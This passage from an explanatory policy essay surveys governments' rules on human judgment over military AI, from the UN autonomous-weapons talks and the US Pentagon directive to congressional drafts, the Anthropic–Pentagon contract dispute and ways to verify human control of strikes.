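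This objection is harder to answer than the one about speed, because adding another procedure tends to make the problem worse. A headquarters can do better by having few checks and testing whether they still work. If reviewers have approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting a few wrong recommendations among the real ones would show which, provided that a separate safeguard stops anyone from acting on them. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the commander should cut the number of targets until they catch them again.

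## What do governments require, and where do they disagree?

Governments have said a lot about human involvement in military AI, but very little of it binds them. This matters because a headquarters can drop good procedures when it is in a hurry, unless a higher authority can enforce them. Every armed force must obey the laws of war, and states broadly agree that people, not machines, are accountable for what happens. The rest consists of an unfinished UN text, a few voluntary declarations, and national policies that defence ministries can mostly rewrite themselves.

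### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts has been working on a draft, known as the "rolling text", that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. Its other measures include limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, training for users, and steps to reduce automation bias among operators.

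The draft rightly mentions automation bias but sets no standard for how far states must reduce it. A ministry could give its operators a single lecture on the subject and claim to have complied.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that states instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

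Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters mainly argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Red Cross, which said it regretted the outcome, also wants a treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users can't predict, and restrict other autonomous weapons.

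The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier working paper, Russia had insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

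China's position is harder to classify. Its 2022 working paper for the talks distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons, and described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn behavior beyond what people expect. China has also said that it could support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, it would restrict China very little, since hardly any commander would want such a weapon.

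Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about how much human decision-making it requires, and an express rule would leave less room for disagreement. The better objection to a treaty is that the countries most likely to build such weapons may not join it. In the 1990s, states frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states now discuss autonomous weapons, negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Many countries gave up mines because of that treaty, so a partial ban can achieve a good deal, though it is most likely to fail where a government thinks it may soon have to fight.

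Leaving the text's legal force undecided keeps the United States and Russia in the negotiations. It also means delegates must draft for two years without knowing whether the text will bind anyone, and cautious governments will probably bargain as if it might.

### Voluntary declarations

Two sets of voluntary commitments cover military AI more widely. In 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Under its clause on training, everyone who uses a military AI system or approves its use should understand the system's capabilities and limitations well enough to judge its use in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This is close to a definition of an informed decision.

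The other set comes from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that began in The Hague in 2023. About 35 states, not including the United States or China, endorsed its *Pathways to Action* at the 2026 summit in Spain. Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate level of human involvement depends on, among other things, the operational context, what the system does, and people's training and fatigue. Under paragraph 13, states should involve the relevant personnel in development and testing. Operators and those in the chain of command should also have a structured period of training and familiarisation before they use a system in operations.

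Diplomatic texts rarely mention fatigue, though it matters a great deal in a campaign that lasts for months. The watch officer who had ninety seconds to confirm the warehouse strike could cite paragraph 12 to argue that her involvement was inadequate. But the text only invites states to act and sets no minimum time or maximum workload, so her commander could answer that ninety seconds was appropriate in the circumstances.

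### The American directive

American policy is more detailed than either declaration. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets a general standard of appropriate human judgment and also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The controls must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions".

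Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If a supplier retrains a weapon's model every few weeks, someone must decide each time whether the weapon needs new approval.

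Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. There is good reason for this second exemption, since there isn't time for a long discussion about each incoming missile, and the testing requirements still apply. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode, the type of system that killed three allied airmen in 2003.

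The directive is an internal order that department personnel must follow, but nobody outside the department can enforce it, and the department can rewrite it. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters when the current version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

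Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, though it may be true of American practice. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human intervention, and sets out how to get them approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds neither reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack nor an official statement that it has not.

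The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. On a loose reading of "group", they are, and the swarm needs no senior review. Yet a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away by then, and the drones may find a different unit's tanks, or tanks whose crews are trying to surrender.

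### The revision and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a further review every year. Its general aim is to speed up the adoption of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It requires a curriculum to teach national security staff about the capabilities and limitations of current AI, and it requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. The order does not contain the phrase "human judgment". It places responsibility with commanders and heads of agencies.

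No revised directive appears to be public. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review as the one in force on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. According to a summary by the Russian tabloid Life.ru (2026), Bloomberg has seen internal documents about a change to targeting doctrine, which reportedly gives AI a more important role in choosing targets in future wars. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't show whether the doctrine also changes what people must check.

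Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software, and whether the unit that develops autonomous weapons had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, was less worried. He trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons and thinks the greater opportunity lies with Congress.

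The order responds to a real problem. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version of a machine-learning system can take longer than its supplier needs to produce the next one. Instead of shortening reviews, they would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development and problems are found while they are still cheap to fix. Because firms could consult these advisers as they wished, the arrangement would probably help a company that wants its product to pass, but it wouldn't do much about one that prefers not to ask. Advisers who helped to shape a weapon also shouldn't make the final decision on it.

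Congress may write some of these requirements into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
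- Systems must allow people to supervise them, to intervene or end an attack, and to take manual control if something fails.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
- The department must keep a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

As NOTUS noted, the draft still doesn't specify what counts as appropriate judgment. But requiring that people be able to intervene would be a considerable change. Under a strict reading, it would rule out a loitering munition that searches for a radar after jamming has cut its link, which the present directive might permit. A looser reading would allow the munition if an operator could abort the attack until the jamming began.

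The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its members don't see human judgment as a reason to limit their use. The draft bill also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

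### Control, judgment and oversight

British policy shows that we may learn little from a government's choice of noun. The Cove quotes two British formulas. The Ministry of Defence asks for "appropriate human oversight" in its rules on AI, while the policy framework around those rules refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The second formula combines the campaigners' phrase with an adjective close to the American one. NATO's principles on AI mention judgment, care and responsibility, but not control.

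| Text | What it asks of people | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | No | None so far |
| *Pathways to Action* | Judgement that AI supports and does not replace | Yes | Voluntary |
| NATO principles | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Yes | Political commitment by members |
| British policy | Appropriate oversight; meaningful control through context-appropriate involvement | Yes | Binds the ministry, which can change it |
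| US directive | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No | Binds the department, which can change it |
| US Senate draft | Appropriate judgment, with the power to supervise and intervene | In general terms | Would be law if Congress passed it |

Nearly all government standards use the word "appropriate" or something similar. The US government told the UN in 2016 that it had left its standard vague on purpose, but a government that decides for itself what is appropriate can nearly always claim to have met the standard.

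The choice between "control" and "judgment" matters mainly for weapons that nobody can call back after launch. Even for those weapons, it matters less than whether a text sets a minimum rule that applies in all circumstances. Such a rule could forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people, or require that the person who approves a strike has seen evidence less than a day old. The Red Cross wants rules of the first kind, and the United States has resisted them.

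### Weapons alone, or software that recommends targets

Most of the cases from Gaza and Iran fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons. The UN group's mandate covers only such weapons. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so its senior review does not cover Maven's work in planning strikes and would not cover a system like Lavender. Software that proposes a thousand targets a day therefore does not need approval from the three senior officials who may have to approve a drone that picks its own target among empty trucks. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, including any agents the US military may build to hack its adversaries.

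The House Armed Services Committee wants to change this. Its version of the defence bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would include software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls it a "big change". He says traditional planning involves many people with different expertise checking one another's work, while software may take the same factors into account without anyone being able to see how.

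*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes another way to widen the rules. It would count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct an attack on them without further human intervention, even if it runs only on a server. This is sensible because the software makes the decision and the drone only carries it out. But the definition would still exclude Maven as long as a person approves each strike, however quickly. The House wording does cover the approvals that have caused most of the concern.

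The main argument against the House approach is that almost anything can influence a strike, including a weather forecast or a program that schedules aircraft repairs. Senior officials could not review every update to every planning tool, and an armed force that tried would lose useful software. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, who supports oversight by Congress, worries that the restrictions won't loosen fast enough as the tools improve. The Pentagon could answer much of the main argument by applying the restrictions only to software that nominates targets, estimates civilian harm or recommends a weapon for a particular strike, since errors in those three jobs can most directly kill someone.

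Of the issues governments disagree on, this question of scope probably matters most for civilians at present. A treaty that strictly limited autonomous weapons but ignored decision support would not have protected the school in Minab. Witnesses at the congressional hearing that Oliverio reported on in September also said their concern went beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

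When the law leaves a question open, a supplier may try to settle it by contract. Anthropic, whose model Claude is used in Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use and rejected these conditions on 27 February 2026. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence work.

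The government's case is partly that commanders answer to elected leaders and the law, while companies answer to their owners. A firm that can forbid autonomous weapons might later forbid something the country badly needs. The government also argues that a unit relying on a model in combat has to know that the supplier won't switch it off or quietly change it. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can do either. It also requires them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that observers largely see the contract rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

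One argument for letting developers limit how their models are used is that they often know better than their customers where a model fails, and setting limits is one way to act on that knowledge. Companies are also normally free to decide what they sell, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the Pentagon's refusal as a clear sign that it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards of its own.

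The courts are divided so far. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another designation, made under a separate law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). These cases are about speech and supply-chain security, so they won't settle how much human control a weapon needs.

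The government's two worries call for different remedies. A supplier that can disable a model during a battle endangers the soldiers who depend on it, whatever the supplier's motives, so the Pentagon has good reason to insist on protection against this. It could do so and still agree in writing not to put a model in charge of a weapon, because that promise does not require the supplier to be able to turn the model off. The two issues are harder to separate when a company has trained its model to refuse certain tasks, because the limit is then built into the model.

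"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it seems, because American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The phrase covers any such weapon that passes the Pentagon's own review, under a directive that the Pentagon is rewriting. The government has a good argument that a private company shouldn't set these limits, but the argument would be more persuasive if Congress had set some.

### How anyone could check

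Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see whether a person approved a drone's last attack. Taking the drone apart would show them what it can do, but not what orders its crew followed, and those orders may require approval one day and not the next. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although operators make the final decision to attack.

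Even after an attack, it is hard to establish whether a human controlled the weapon. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which had hunted retreating forces without needing a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer says that a human operator carries out its strikes, and wreckage could not show which account was correct.

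The alternative is to check records. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states store evidence of the human decision behind each attack and give a treaty body a short code computed from that record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. If someone questioned a strike, the state could disclose the record and show that it had existed at the time. This would protect military secrets fairly well, but a state could still leave an attack out of the system unless somebody else already knew about it. Even a complete record of an officer's approval would not show whether she had read the file on the attack before approving it.

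Governments have agreed to much less than this. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* encourages them to keep audit trails and, where security allows, to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. An ally could learn from such exchanges whether another country's reviews are serious, but a rival would have little reason to believe what it was told.

Checking is difficult even within one country. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through the directive's review, the Pentagon said it could not comment on particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as sharing little about how it applies the policy. The Senate draft would help by requiring the department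 to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, whose members can read classified material.

The Pentagon could also publish each year how many systems it reviewed, sent back for changes and rejected, without revealing details of any weapon. Outsiders would then at least know whether the review ever stops a system.
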